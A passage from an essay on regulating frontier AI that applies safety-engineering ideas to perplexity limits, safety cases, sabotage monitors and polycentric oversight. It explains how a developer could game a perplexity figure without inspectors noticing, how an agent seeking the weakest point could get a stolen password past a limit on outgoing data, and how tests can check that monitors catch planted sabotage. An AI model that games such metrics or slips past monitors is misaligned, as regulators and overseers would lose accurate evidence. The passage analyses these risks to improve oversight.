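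Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

A developer might game a model's perplexity by lowering the probabilities it gives to correct tokens. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the developer lowered that probability to 0.5 while keeping the token the most likely one, the perplexity would rise to 2, but the model's best guesses would not change. An inspector who received only the reported figure, or only the altered model, could not detect the change.

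The objection about reinforcement learning is more serious because it applies even if everyone is honest. Training a model by rewarding results can make it much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity and very different abilities, just as two reactors could have the same catalyst reading and very different temperatures. A perplexity limit could help or hurt oversight. It might help keep models' reasoning visible, because lower perplexity is linked to unwritten reasoning, but more reinforcement learning could give models more control over what they write.

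Perplexity could still be one of several tripwires, alongside tests of what models can do. A company that crossed any of them would have to justify its safeguards. Using perplexity alone would give a false sense of security about models whose abilities came from later training, and no measure of ability shows what a model is disposed to do.

### Safety cases

In many industries, companies justify their safeguards in a safety case, a structured set of claims that a system is safe, with evidence for each. OpenAI has introduced safety cases for its models. It has also introduced a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

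A regulator that relies on a safety case is using a process model supplied by the company it is supposed to control. There are good reasons for this, since the company knows its system best and the regulator could hardly write the case itself. Nuclear operators also write their own safety cases, but Wahlström and Rollenhagen explain that these rest on computer predictions that engineers have checked against experiments. They also use a short list of threats that the design must withstand. If a plant can cope with the worst event in a group, nobody needs to analyse the milder ones.

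Designing for the worst event covers the others only if people can rank the events by severity. A bigger hole in a pipe is generally worse, but for an AI agent the ranking may be misleading. A limit on outgoing data might stop an agent from copying a model's weights, which are very large files, but would let through a stolen 20-character password. An agent looking for the weakest point would not choose the event that the designers considered worst.

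Independent checks can miss errors if the checkers start from the company's own material. Leveson's analysis of the lost Milstar satellite describes such a case. An engineer typed a constant into the launch software as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The company's quality staff checked that the form had all the right signatures. One team at an independent contractor compared the constant with a "truth baseline" from the developer, which contained the same mistake, so the numbers matched. Another team checked the correct value in the design documents but never received the flight version, and no one tested the numbers used in flight.

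A regulator can test a safety case like any other model, by asking for predictions and comparing them with readings the company did not choose. If a case claims that monitors catch 95% of sabotage attempts, the regulator can have outsiders plant attempts in the system actually in use, as overseers can plant violations to check a summariser. If far more than 5% get through, the model is wrong. Such tests miss kinds of sabotage that nobody has thought of, but they can find errors in the system actually in use. A test of the flight version would have caught the Milstar error.

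### Criticism of the control hierarchy

All of this assumes that organisations behave somewhat like control loops, with commands going down and feedback coming up. In *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness* (2017), Lintern and Kugler argued that Leveson's hierarchy makes the exchanges between levels too formal and leaves out the thinking that makes organisations work. They want managers to add mindfulness, the organisational theorist Karl Weick's term for staying constantly alert to small signs of trouble and being ready to defer to whoever knows most.

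They also point out that a rule that removes one hazard can create another. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that passengers could not force open. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight used such a door to lock out the captain and crashed the aircraft. Hazard analysis also does not protect anyone from hazards that people know about and ignore.

That last point fits Walkerton well. The missing duty to report was a defect in the hierarchy, and it is easy to see in Leveson's diagram of the water system. But the five warnings in early 2000 did reach the ministry through the proper channel. The person who received them needed enough curiosity to doubt the utility's answer, and adding another link to the hierarchy would not have supplied it.

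However, the evidence for mindfulness, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) examine in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, comes from air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers. These have stable, well-understood technology and can usually delay a flight if conditions look dangerous. The space shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that NASA had not fully resolved. AI developers' situation is much closer to the shuttle's. Alert staff can notice that something is odd, but if nobody understands the system, they may have no idea what it means.

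In practice, Lintern and Kugler disagree with Leveson about how much to specify in advance. They do not reject hierarchy, and she is less rigid than their account suggests, since she accepts that managers may set objectives and leave the methods to others. For AI, fixed duties make most sense for reporting, because people under commercial pressure are likely to find reasons not to report. Interpreting the reports requires judgement, so regulators will need to pay for experienced staff who have enough time to do it.

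### Polycentric control

Wahlström and Rollenhagen discuss a looser arrangement called polycentric control, in which parts of a system have their own goals and controls and nobody directs them all. Its main appeal is that each controller needs a model of only a small part of the system, and people can check a model that small. They also think many real systems already work this way. But polycentric control is less predictable, because nothing ensures that the separate controllers act for the good of the whole. Some accidents have happened because automatic and manual controls worked against each other. Wahlström and Rollenhagen want a thorough assessment and new design rules before anyone adopts the idea for safety-critical systems.

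AI oversight is already polycentric. California, the European Commission, AISI and the US government each receive different information and have different powers, and companies set many of their own limits. This has advantages over a single regulator. If one body loses its budget, as Ontario's ministry did, the others can still oversee companies. A company would also have to mislead several bodies at once to hide a problem.

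Several bodies read the 1998 inspection report on Walkerton's water, and all of them left it to somebody else to act. When several bodies share oversight, they need a rule about who must act on a warning and who else must be told. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments. If it does, AISI and the European Commission could lose access to the systems they most need to test.
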